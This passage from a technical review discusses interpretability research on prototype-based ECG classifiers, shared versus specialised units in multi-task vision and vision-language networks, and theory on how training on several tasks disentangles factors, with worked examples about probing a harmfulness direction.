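| All labels, one classifier for all prototypes | 0.9010 | 0.9248 |

The gains are odd if the loss works mainly by organising related diagnoses, because the shape branch has the most labels to organise and gained only 0.003. The large gain is in a branch with three labels, where one badly predicted label can change the average a lot.

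In the last two rows, the pairwise loss helped nearly twice as much when every label could draw on every prototype as when each label used only its own branch. This may be because the loss makes prototypes more informative about labels other than their own. If so, it improves accuracy by increasing the sharing of prototypes between labels, which a one-label caption leaves out. Sethi and colleagues did not measure this, and the single classifier also differs from the separate ones in other ways.

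### Naming prototypes after training

In the first stage of ProtoSSL, Song and colleagues trained a bank of 1,000 prototypes on unlabelled ECGs. They divided each ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows and recorded how strongly each prototype matched its best window, which gave a list of 1,000 activations per ECG. Training made these lists similar for ECGs from the same patient and dissimilar for ECGs from different patients. Another loss spread the prototypes out.

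Training without labels keeps them from pulling a prototype to the wrong place, but co-occurrence can still affect prototypes. A patient with two chronic heart conditions is likely to show both in each recording, so a prototype for the combination would serve this training objective well.

Once a task with labels arrives, each prototype needs a name. Song and colleagues compute a score for every prototype k and label l:

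Q_kl = (mean activation with l − mean activation without l) / √(½ (variance with l + variance without l))

If a prototype's activation averages 0.6 on ECGs with the label and 0.4 on ECGs without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, the score is 1. The score is a standard measure of effect size, similar to Cohen's d.

A linear program then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. In the simplest case, where each label gets one prototype, it is

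maximise Σ_k Σ_l Q_kl s_kl

subject to Σ_k s_kl = 1 for every label l, and Σ_l s_kl ≤ 1 for every prototype k

where s_kl is 1 if prototype k goes to label l and 0 otherwise. The first condition gives every label exactly one prototype. The second makes the assignment exclusive, so that no prototype goes to two labels. For several prototypes per label, each label simply gets several slots.

An invented example with two prototypes shows what exclusivity does:

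| | Score for label A | Score for label B |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Assigning prototype 1 to A and prototype 2 to B gives a total of 2.4, and the reverse gives 1.5. So prototype 1 is named "A". It still carries evidence for B, and it separates ECGs with B from those without it better than the prototype named "B" does.

A prototype can even be named after the label for which it scores lower. If prototype 1 scored 1.3 for A and 1.4 for B, the best assignment would still name it "A", because B has another good prototype and A does not. If A were removed from the task, the same prototype would be named "B". The name therefore depends on the other labels and prototypes as well as on what the prototype detects.

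This matters most when nearly every prototype in the bank must be assigned. Song and colleagues assign 14 prototypes to each label, so PTB-XL's 71 labels use 994 of the 1,000. The program can leave out only six and must name the rest after a diagnosis, whether or not they fit one well. On EchoNext, a set of ECGs with 12 labels, the same rule uses 168 prototypes, which leaves far more choice about which ones to assign.

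Many of the names seem to reflect something real. Song and colleagues ran the assignment separately on three ECG datasets and compared the results for six diagnoses. If they had picked 14 prototypes at random for each dataset, any two datasets would share about 0.2 prototypes per diagnosis, but the actual overlap was far higher. For example, they assigned prototype 394 to right bundle branch block in all three datasets. Its closest match in the unlabelled training data was an ECG with that condition. This is good evidence that the prototype responds to a sign of the condition, though the sign could also support other labels.

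After assignment, the method projects each prototype onto the closest window from an ECG with the assigned label and then trains a classifier for each label. Each classifier receives the activations of all the assigned prototypes, including those for other labels. With PTB-XL, each classifier has 994 readout weights, 14 of which are for its own label's prototypes.

On EchoNext, Song and colleagues found that the classifiers slightly favour a label's own prototypes, with nine sizes of training set and all five random seeds. With the full training set, a rise of one standard deviation in a prototype's activation multiplied a label's odds by a factor that was, on average, about 3% larger for the label's own 14 prototypes than for the other 154. Song and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to a strong penalty that shrinks all the weights, and partly to labels that occur together,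 because one label's prototypes can then be legitimate evidence for another. Since the 3% is an average, some individual prototypes may still count heavily for a label they are not named after.

In the earlier example, B's readout weights are 0.4 for prototype 1 and 0.3 for prototype 2. If both prototypes have an activation of 2, they contribute 0.8 and 0.6 to B's score. Prototype 1 is assigned exclusively to A, but it still contributes more to B's score than B's own prototype does. An explanation of B that shows only B's own prototype therefore omits the larger contribution, and one that shows both prototypes presents a picture captioned "A" as the main reason for B.

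The most accurate version of the bank also depends more on labels. Song and colleagues report an AUC of 0.881 on PTB-XL when they leave the prototypes unchanged, and 0.911 when they train them further with labels after assignment. A network trained on PTB-XL's labels from the start reaches 0.900. The further training uses a cluster loss and a separation loss, so it reintroduces the pull that can misplace prototypes on ECGs with several diagnoses.

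### What the raters judged

Doctors and medical students rated the prototypes of both ECG systems. In Sethi and colleagues' review, a cardiologist and an internist scored every prototype from 1 to 5 on how representative it was of its diagnosis and how clear its signal was. The cardiologist's scores averaged 4.29 for representativeness and 4.48 for clarity, and the internist's averaged 3.59 and 4.73.

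These ratings do not test ambiguity, because the reviewers only judged whether each prototype was a typical case of the diagnosis shown with it. They saw no test ECGs or predictions. A prototype with textbook Q waves could earn a 5 for one type of heart attack and count just as strongly for three others. A prototype that shows a second diagnosis alongside its own could also earn a 5. The reviewers rated only the final network's prototypes, so their ratings can't show whether the pairwise loss made them better or worse. To test ambiguity, a researcher could hide the caption, ask which of the 71 diagnoses the segment supports, and compare the answers with the readout weights.

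Song and colleagues' study also included predictions. Seven final-year medical students examined 20 ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses, and compared ProtoSSL's untouched bank with a prototype network trained on PTB-XL's labels. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the test ECG.

| Judged good | ProtoSSL | Trained with labels |
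|---|---|---|
| Prototype as an example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Match between prototype and test ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Each figure is based on 140 judgements, so the first row compares 128 judgements with 93. The reported p-value of 0.0156 on both measures is the smallest the test allows with seven people, so the difference went in the same direction for all seven. The network trained with labels was still the more accurate of the two on this dataset, so prototypes that help classification can look worse to people.

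The result gives some support to learning prototypes before attaching labels. But ProtoSSL had also trained on a large additional set of ECGs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving labels out. Song and colleagues built a network that learned from that larger set with labels, which would have been the fairer comparison, but the students did not rate it.

The study provides even less evidence about prototypes that serve several labels. Song and colleagues chose ECGs with one dominant abnormality, to reduce confusion from other findings, and kept only cases that both networks got right. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but it removes the cases in which a reader could attach a prototype to the wrong diagnosis. The students also never had to work out a label from the prototypes, the step where people failed with ProtoPool.

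### Labels with evidence in common

ProtoPNet penalises readout weights between a prototype and classes other than its own. Song and colleagues dropped this penalty because it assumes that each example has only one label. In their example, a raised ST segment (the stretch after the heartbeat's main spike) can be evidence for several kinds of heart attack. Low similarity to a prototype of normal rhythm can also support the pacemaker label. Setting such weights to zero would simplify the explanation but remove good evidence.

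They also tried a learned assignment adapted from ProtoPool, which allows several labels to share a prototype. With the prototypes fixed, it reached an AUC of 0.820 on EchoNext's full training set, compared with 0.810 for exclusive assignment. The two were about equal with only 256 training examples, or after further training of the prototypes. The learned version has extra trainable weights, so its small advantage may not come from sharing. It took about ten minutes on the full set, compared with 70 seconds for exclusive assignment.

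The 2025 comparison by Schlinge and colleagues also suggests this, since shared prototypes did well there on multi-label data. People's poor results with ProtoPool came from tasks with mutually exclusive classes, where a prototype shared by ten species does little to show which one is present. When several labels can be true, such a prototype may be correct evidence for all of them. A caption that lists those labels with their readout weights would then describe it better than any single name.

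## Shared and specialised units in vision networks trained on several tasks

Vision networks often perform quite different tasks on the same photograph, such as naming the main object, outlining every object and estimating how far away each point is. Labels of a single kind, such as bird species or chest diseases, unsurprisingly draw on the same evidence. Different tasks may not, since fur helps a network name a rabbit but hardly helps it judge distance. A network trained on such varied tasks might therefore have some units dedicated to each. If it did, an explanation that named one of those units would also identify the task it served.

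### Where the architecture allows sharing

In the simplest design, all tasks share a trunk and each has its own head. In *DPNeXt* (2026), for example, a pretrained image network with fixed weights feeds a decoder that produces one grid with 256 channels. Three separate heads use this grid to segment the image into labelled regions, estimate depth and mark boundaries. Every head can use every channel, but training can leave some of a head's weights near zero, so tasks with a common trunk can share channels but don't have to.

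In a branching network, all tasks can use the units up to some layer, where the network splits into separate layers for each task. Units after the split can serve only one task.

Mixture-of-experts networks learn more of the division between shared and specialised units during training. A layer contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each patch of the image. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that some designs give each task its own router, while others use one router that takes the task as an extra input. Designers can also make some experts common to all tasks. *Multi-Task Dense Prediction Fine-Tuning with Mixture of Fine-Grained Experts* (2025) describes a model in which two experts process every input and a router chooses among the rest.

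The model in *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) adds a shared path and routed experts to a fixed trunk. Removing the shared path reduced the model's gain from multi-task training to 7.74%, and removing the experts reduced it to 7.97%, so the tasks benefited about equally from common and separate processing.

Ordinary training can spread each task over many experts in a mixture-of-experts transformer, as it did in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026). Adding a loss that rewarded matching tasks to experts concentrated most of each task in one expert there, with similar accuracy.

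Experts can also divide the work by content. In *MoE-ViE* (2026), a vision model with routed experts, one expert mainly processed a dog's ears and another its eyes and nose. In a photograph of a meal, one processed the plate and another the food. An expert for dogs' ears could help with any task that involves a dog, although different tasks used the experts in different proportions and routing became more selective in deeper layers.

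In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that a modular structure did not generally guarantee specialised functions in small networks. Specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when resources were tight. This result concerns whole modules, so it is compatible with the finding that a shortage of neurons makes individual neurons polysemantic. A module could specialise in one task while each of its neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

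### Removing units

To find out which tasks a set of units serves, researchers set the units' activations to zero, or to an average value, and measure performance on every task. If P_t is the network's performance on task t, the damage from removing the set S is

D_t(S) = P_t(intact) − P_t(with S removed)

Removing units specialised for task A should give a large D_A and a D_B near zero. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because task A may simply be more fragile. The evidence is much stronger if removing a different set of units harms B but not A, and if removing random sets of the same size has little effect on either task.

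Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used this method to study why the brain has regions specialised for faces. They first trained one network to recognise faces and another to recognise objects. Each performed poorly on the other's task, so the two tasks benefit from different features. They then trained a single network on both tasks, with nothing in its architecture to keep the tasks apart.

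In each layer, Dobs and colleagues identified the channels that mattered most for faces and those that mattered most for objects, then removed one set at a time and tested the network on both face and object recognition. Removing channels from early layers tended to harm both tasks. In deeper layers, removing the face channels mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the object channels mainly harmed object recognition. This division developed without being explicitly built in. The tasks also separated when the researchers replaced faces with other visual categories, but the degree of separation depended on the category.

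This is good evidence that a common trunk can develop specialised channels. But the two tasks also used different pictures. A channel that is active only on faces contributes nothing to a photograph of a chair, so removing it cannot harm the answer. The result may not hold for tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, where the network has to produce both outputs from the same photograph.

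Removing units is still a better test than looking for units that respond to faces, because such units can exist in a network that has not learned any task. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found them in a network with randomly permuted weights.

### Learning a mask for each task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that researchers should examine individual weights, because units can act as mere "wires". A network may pass signals for two tasks through the same unit but compute those signals with different weights.

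The method freezes the weights of a trained network and gives each weight a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9. It then trains only these probabilities on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights, and rounds each probability to zero or one. The resulting mask marks the weights that suffice for the task. Inverting the mask removes only those weights and shows what the rest can do.

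They compare the masks for two tasks in two ways. One divides the number of shared weights by the number that at least one of the tasks uses, and the other by the number in the smaller mask. In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If every addition weight had also served multiplication, the first measure would have been 26% and the second 100%.

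Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The network shared more weights in its first and last layers than in its middle layers, so it separated the two operations to some extent.

In another experiment, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder would have been enough, yet the masks for the two sums hardly overlapped. After Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights in the mask for a + b, a simple feedforward network still got 94% of the c + d sums right, but only 20% of the a + b sums. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. To reuse one adder, the network would have to carry both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, which they think is hard to learn.

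This limits the argument that weight decay favours sharing. A shared unit may incur a smaller weight penalty once the network has it, but training still has to connect both tasks to it. Vision tasks that start from the same image avoid half of this problem because they already share an input.

Csordás and colleagues also applied the method to classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained a mask on nine categories, leaving the output layer's weights for the tenth in place. Accuracy dropped sharply on the tenth category but only a little on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The network therefore relied on some evidence for airplanes that it also used for other categories, and on some that was specific to airplanes.

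The term "specific" needs care here because the penalty removes any weight that isn't needed for the nine categories, even if it normally contributes a little to them. Choosing which weights to keep is also a kind of training, so a mask can uncover a way of doing the task that the intact network did not rely on.

### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Removal and masks show which units a task needs, but not what those units respond to. To find that out, researchers can compare a channel's activations with images in which people have outlined concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 682 concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, or filter, they kept the strongest 0.5% of activations and measured how well their locations overlapped with each outlined concept. They then trained weighted combinations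 of filters to pick out the same concepts.

In the last convolutional layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts. Performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most concepts were therefore spread over several filters.

Filters also served several concepts. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. This is partly because the layer has only 64 filters for 682 concepts, so the average filter has to be the best match for almost 11 concepts, even if the match is poor.

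One filter in the last convolutional layer seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. It helps to identify sheep, horses and cows, so it appears to represent a concept shared by all three.

### Serving one task and meaning one thing

Claims about specialised units often run two things together. One is that removing the unit harms only one task. The other is that the unit responds to only one property of the input. In a trunk with linear heads, the readout weights determine which tasks the unit can affect, while the layers below determine what it responds to. Either can change without the other, so all four combinations are possible, as these invented examples show:

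| | Responds to one property | Responds to unrelated properties |
|---|---|---|
| **Only depth uses it** | Shadows | Shadows and brick textures |
| **Depth and segmentation use it** | Object outlines | Object outlines and lettering |

The torso filter shows that a unit with one meaning in a real network can contribute to more than one label. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, found something similar in larger parts of a network. Tamura trained networks with parallel streams of layers, and most of them came to process colour and shape in different streams. Removing the colour stream reduced accuracy only on animate subjects. Removing the shape stream reduced it on both animate and inanimate subjects, so the stream's recognisable function served both groups.

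Suppose that removing a channel from Dobs and colleagues' network harmed only face recognition. The channel might respond to noses, or to both beards and glasses. The removal test would give the same result either way, because all of these appear on faces.

A single task can contain many labels. Face recognition has one for each person, so a channel used only for this task may still be evidence for hundreds of people.

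### Evidence from larger models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested four tasks on the same 12,000 photographs, which avoids the main weakness of comparing faces with objects. They used two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks were answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, captioning it and matching it to a description (retrieval).

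They ranked neurons by how much each one contributed to the correct answer through the attention heads that the task relied on. (Attention heads move information between positions in the input.) For each task they took the top 1% of neurons, then sorted these into groups according to which tasks' lists they appeared on. Most neurons appeared on only one list. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA's performance lost after removing a group, with negative numbers for improvements and dashes where they report no result:

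| Neurons removed | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reading only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Captions only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Questions and retrieval | 10.7 | – | – | 6.3 |
| Questions and reading | 1.3 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Questions, reading and captions | 1.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 | – |
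| All four tasks | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The first four rows show clear specialisation, even though every task used the same pictures. The neurons shared by questions and retrieval mattered for both tasks. But those shared by questions and reading mattered far more for reading than for questions, so neurons shared by two tasks don't necessarily matter equally to both.

Wang, Hu and Jiang conclude that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones, but their main comparison favours this conclusion by using the most damaging shared groups. Each task belongs to seven shared groups, and in both models exactly one of the seven did more harm than the task's own neurons. The shared groups are smaller, so individual shared neurons may still matter more on average. A fairer summary is that each task relies heavily on one shared group.

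The group of shared neurons that matters most for a task can depend on the pictures. Removing the neurons shared by question answering, reading and captioning reduced LLaVA's captioning performance by 14.3%. When the researchers painted over any text in the photographs, the loss was only 4.4%, while removing the neurons shared by question answering and captioning caused a larger loss of 11.0%. Captioning apparently used the reading neurons when the pictures contained text. A removal test on pictures without text would have missed much of this sharing.

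*TAP-ViTs* (2026) compares neuron importance in a vision transformer across ten visual tasks. For several pairs of tasks, the patterns of importance were nearly unrelated. This also suggests specialisation, but importance scores do not show what the neurons respond to.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, come closer to answering both questions at once. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They then measured which features three linear heads used for classification, segmentation and depth, scoring each feature's importance by its average contribution.

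The heads used largely different features. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed outlines and boundaries. Those for depth mainly responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in texture or sharpness. Some depth features combined several of these cues, so a feature can matter to one task without having a simple meaning.

Classification also used features that are easy to misread. For several animal classes, one of the three most important features was active everywhere except on the animal, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heatmap of such a feature highlights the background, so the network can appear to have relied on the scenery even though the feature depends on the animal being there.

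How separate the tasks appear also depends on whether one counts dictionary features or single activations. Each feature is a direction spread over many of DINOv2's 768 activations, so two tasks can use different features and still draw on the same activations. An experiment that removed single activations might therefore show that tasks share units, even though Fel and colleagues found specialised features.

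DINOv2 had also finished training before anyone attached the three heads. The heads selected different subsets of the features it had already learned, so this experiment can't show whether training on several tasks would have separated the features by task.

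## How additional tasks can separate concepts

Training a network on more labels can, under some conditions, separate its concepts, even though labels that share inner layers often share units too. When several tasks depend on the same few underlying factors in different proportions, a network that performs all of them well has to represent the factors separately. It does so with a different direction in its activation space for each factor, so a single unit can still respond to several factors.

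Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved a theorem to this effect and tested it in small networks.

### From answers to a position

In their setting, every input has D hidden factors, recorded in a list of numbers x that the network never sees. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of x that a fixed nonlinear function has scrambled without losing information. It then answers several yes-or-no questions about x at once. The answer to question i is yes if c_i · x is greater than the threshold b_i, where the vector c_i sets how the question depends on each factor. With two factors, x is a point on a plane, and each answer depends on which side of a straight line the point lies.

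The vectors c_i form the rows of a matrix C. The theorem requires at least as many questions as factors. C must have full rank, which means that any change in the factors changes the distance to at least one of the lines. The measurements must contain some noise, and the network must be optimal, meaning that it outputs the correct probabilities given the measurements. Under these conditions, the network's internal state must contain the best available estimate of x. If the outputs pass through a sigmoid, a weighted sum of the activations closely approximates each factor.

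The proof resembles locating a phone from its distances to several masts. Let μ be the average of n measurements (before the scrambling), σ the standard deviation of the noise, and k_i the distance from μ to line i, with a minus sign on the "no" side. The correct probability of "yes" is

p_i = Φ(k_i √n / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ always increases, so each probability corresponds to exactly one distance:

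k_i = (σ / √n) Φ⁻¹(p_i)

In the experiments σ was 0.2 and n was 20, which makes σ/√n about 0.045. A probability of 84% then puts the estimate 0.045 from the line, and a probability of 98% puts it about 0.09 away. Distances from enough different lines leave only one possible position:

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ (k + b)

The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ once its input is rescaled by a constant, so each label's score before the sigmoid is roughly proportional to a distance. Since these scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, the factors are also weighted sums of those activations.

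This argument depends on the noise. Without it, the correct probability is exactly 0 or 1 at any distance from the line, so the answers show which side of the line a point is on but not how far away it is.

### What the trained networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update 64 activations after every measurement, on tasks with two factors. They then froze the weights and fitted a linear decoder to predict the factors from the final activations. In a more demanding test, they fitted the decoder on three quadrants of the map and tested it on the fourth. The median r², the share of the factors' variance that the decoder explained, was 0.96 in the fourth quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four. Even a perfect network could reach only 0.976, because the average of 20 noisy measurements still contains some error.

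Small one-layer versions of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, gave similar results. In both types of network, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors. In the transformers, it became almost perfect once there were as many tasks as factors, while in recurrent networks with many factors it improved more gradually. The number of tasks therefore only has to grow as fast as the number of factors, even though the number of regions in the factor space grows exponentially.

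Decoding stayed good up to a correlation of 0.97 between the two factors and dropped sharply only when they always took the same value. This fits the earlier account of merged labels, although real data may contain too few examples in which the factors differ.

Decoders also generalised better from networks trained with more noise, although these networks classified less accurately. Training on three tasks with extra noise could work as well as training on twelve with less noise.

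The directions used to read the two factors were nearly orthogonal, in recurrent networks with many tasks and in transformers from the start. This matters for anyone who wants to change a concept, because pushing the activations along the direction used to read one factor leaves the reading of the other unchanged only if the two directions are orthogonal. Vafidis and colleagues prove that orthogonality follows when random tasks greatly outnumber factors, but their proof covers decoders applied to the scores. The outputs do not determine the angles in the layer below, so the near-orthogonality found there is an experimental result that may not hold in other networks.

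### Separate directions, mixed units

In both types of network, individual units still responded to both factors, even though only about 10% of the recurrent network's units were active at a time.

In a simplified case, one neuron's activation is topic plus harmfulness and another's is topic minus harmfulness. An auditor who lists the neurons related to harmfulness will find both, but each tracks topic as closely as it tracks harmfulness. An alarm on the first neuron would therefore also go off for harmless requests on certain topics. Half the difference between the two activations equals harmfulness, so a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a concept, would find it.

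A probe can therefore succeed where a list of neurons fails. The formula for μ would give the probe's weights directly if researchers knew C, but in a real network they don't, so they need labelled examples of the concept to fit the probe. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that the definition of disentanglement should no longer require one unit per factor. That is reasonable for a monitor, which can read any direction, but less helpful to someone given an explanation that names a single unit.

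### Choosing tasks for topic and harmfulness

Suppose a company trains a network to sort incoming requests, which vary in topic, from everyday to highly technical, and in harmfulness. The first task is to send technical requests to a specialist team. It depends only on topic, so its vector is (1, 0). The second task is to estimate how long an answer will take. It depends mostly on topic and slightly on harmfulness, because harmful requests need some extra checks, so its vector is (1, 0.1).

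These two tasks have full rank, so an optimal network would encode both factors. A real network makes errors. If the distances k_i have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of each estimated factor is that variance multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of (CᵀC)⁻¹. Here

CᵀC = [2, 0.1; 0.1, 0.01]

(CᵀC)⁻¹ = [1, −10; −10, 200]

The error variance is unchanged for topic but multiplied by 200 for harmfulness. Recovering harmfulness requires subtracting the first distance from the second and multiplying the result by 10, which multiplies the variance of each of the two errors by 100.

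| Tasks | Multiplier for topic | Multiplier for harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.5 | no estimate possible |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 1 | 200 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a task that depends only on harmfulness lowers its multiplier from 200 to about 1. This is expected even without the theorem, since the new task is a harmfulness detector with its own readout weights. The last row is more surprising because neither task isolates harmfulness. One rises with it and the other falls, and together they determine it as well as a dedicated task would.

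Full rank also doesn't guarantee a strong training signal. If both factors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and both lines pass through zero, the first two tasks have different answers on only 2.5% of requests. A network that ignored harmfulness would still get the second task right 97.5% of the time, but it would get the task (0, 1) right only half the time.

The multipliers depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when all the scores come from the same inner layers. An error shared by the first two tasks would cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other, so it would not affect the estimate of harmfulness. But it would remain in the estimate of topic, no matter how many similar tasks the company added.

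If no task depends on harmfulness, the theorem guarantees nothing about it, and the network may discard it. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained feedforward networks on inputs with five hidden factors. After training on a single task, the last inner layer had collapsed to roughly one dimension, the one that gave the answer. After training on two tasks, it mainly kept two dimensions, and decoders for individual factors did badly.

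A monitor that developers add later can't restore distinctions the network has lost. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) states a theorem that if two inputs have the same internal representation, no later classifier that receives only the representation can give them different answers. A network can lose these distinctions and still be highly accurate on its original task. The paper compares pairs of image classifiers whose scores on the original task differed by only 0.004 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. One network in each pair had also learned to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. With few labelled examples of those tasks, it scored 0.17 higher on them than the other network.

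However, the loss is often only partial. In a related comparison, the advantage shrank from 0.17 to 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the later tasks came with full training data. The ordinary networks had probably kept most of the distinctions, but in a form that took many examples to learn.

A probe also needs its direction to have the same meaning on every input. Meng and colleagues applied a reversible change of coordinates to each image's representation, and the change varied from image to image. This destroyed no information, but the score on later tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.02, then returned to 0.41 when they undid the changes. If harmfulness had one direction in medical conversations and another in legal ones, a single probe could fail in the same way.

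### Lining up units with factors

Training on several tasks can also make individual units somewhat more specific. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, used three image datasets with known factors, such as an object's position and size. For each dataset, they created ten tasks by feeding the true factors into ten random networks and using the outputs as targets. The ten tasks shared one encoder, and each had its own head with several layers.

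The encoders were scored on four standard measures, which mostly reward a close match between single units and single factors. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how much more information the most informative unit carries about a factor than the second most informative unit does. In almost every comparison, the multi-task encoders scored higher than even the best of ten encoders trained on one task each. Separate heads also gave higher scores than one shared head.

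Part of this advantage may come from multi-task encodings keeping more factors. Maziarka and colleagues reconstructed sharp images from the multi-task encodings but blurry ones from a single-task encoding. The multi-task units were also less cleanly separated than those in networks built for separation, which is compatible with the mixed units that Vafidis and colleagues found. It is also unclear whether separation helps performance. Heads that received the true factors made the smallest errors on two of the collections and the largest on the third.

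A designer needs a further constraint to get one unit per factor reliably. Lachapelle and colleagues limit the number of units each task can use. Their proof also requires that, for each factor, the tasks that don't depend on it together cover all the other factors. The pair (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) fails this condition because both tasks depend on topic, and adding (0, 1) satisfies it. With three factors, the condition can be met without a task that depends on only one factor. For example, one task can depend on topic and harmfulness, another on harmfulness and tone, and a third on topic and tone.

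The proof allows the factors to be correlated. In tests on rendered scenes, Lachapelle and colleagues' method matched units to factors even when the correlations were strong, whereas a method that assumed independent factors did much worse. Their method's weak point is that accuracy on new data does not show how strongly to penalise readout weights, since tangled units can predict just as well as separated ones. On a benchmark of ordinary photographs, different tasks reused many of the same units, so the method does not rule out shared concepts.

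In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) constrain the activations instead. Their factors are categorical, such as an object's shape or colour. They divide the last inner layer into groups, and within each group the most active unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. If the groups match the factors in number and size, the tasks have full rank, and the network solves them perfectly, then each category has its own unit. Ordinary activations can be replaced with their sums and differences, but adding two of these groups would not give a group with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so only the order can change.

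Training such a network is less reliable than the proof suggests. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks, and those three had one unit per category. When each group had ten units, more than any factor needed, four of five runs succeeded. In the fifth, two units could each stand for either of two categories, and only the activity of another group showed which one. On simple images, three of five runs separated all 29 categories, and the other two separated 26 and 28.

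Gutheil and colleagues' theory requires as many tasks as there are categories in total, which was 25 in the first experiment. In practice, 20 were enough, probably because the fifth category of each factor can be identified by ruling out the other four. With fewer than 20 tasks, training never reached a perfect solution.

### The assumptions and real tasks

Nobody knows how many factors a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text has, so it's impossible to check that the tasks cover them all. But a monitor needs only one concept, and for that case the algebra behind the theorem gives a weaker condition, which is that the concept's vector must be a weighted sum of the tasks' vectors. Counting labels doesn't show whether this condition holds, because ten slightly different ratings of rudeness, for example, add ten rows to C that point in nearly the same direction.

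Real training data are also patchy. A label may apply to only some inputs, and most examples have only some of the labels. Johnston and Fusi tested this with their five factors. They fitted a classifier or a linear decoder on one half of the factor space, tested it on the other half, and counted the training tasks a network needed before each test went well:

| Training tasks | Classifier above 90% correct | Decoder r² above 0.8 |
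|---|---|---|
| Random linear tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Very unequal numbers of yes and no | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to part of the factor space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has the label of one task only | 11 | 14 |

Messy labels therefore raised the number of tasks needed for separation but did not prevent it. The last row seems to conflict with another experiment by Vafidis and colleagues, in which a recurrent network learned two tasks one at a time. That network developed an independent solution for each task, and nobody could have decoded both factors from its activations. The results probably differ because this network received a signal naming the current task and gave only that task's answer, whereas Johnston and Fusi's networks had to produce every answer on every example, even though training corrected only one. If so, a developer doesn't need complete labels but should avoid telling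 the network which label training will use.

The assumption that tasks have linear boundaries is harder to defend. Whether a request is harmful may depend on a particular combination of substance, quantity and purpose, which a weighted sum may not capture. Johnston and Fusi tested an extreme case by dividing the factor space into cells and randomly assigning "yes" or "no" to each. Networks that learned only these random tasks did not recover the factors. When 15 linear tasks were added, the factors remained largely separate even with more than 45 random tasks. The linear tasks reinforce one another because they all use the same five dimensions, while each random task favors a different representation. Vafidis and colleagues found a similar tolerance when they alternated linear tasks with questions about the product of two factors, with r² in unseen quadrants still at 0.94.

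Correct probabilities are also a demanding requirement. At a distance of 0.3 from a line, with the noise used in the experiments, the correct probability differs from certainty by less than one in ten billion, so the loss barely changes if the network gets the distance wrong. A classifier that is nearly always certain may therefore be accurate and still hold little information about distance. In practice, each factor needs some lines close to the point, or enough noise to make distant lines informative.

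Noise may matter less for separating factors when there are more of them. Vafidis and colleagues describe Johnston and Fusi's experiments as noise-free, yet the networks in those experiments separated five factors. The network that Vafidis and colleagues trained with two factors and no noise did not form a continuous map. Johnston and Fusi also found weaker separation with fewer factors, which could explain the difference.

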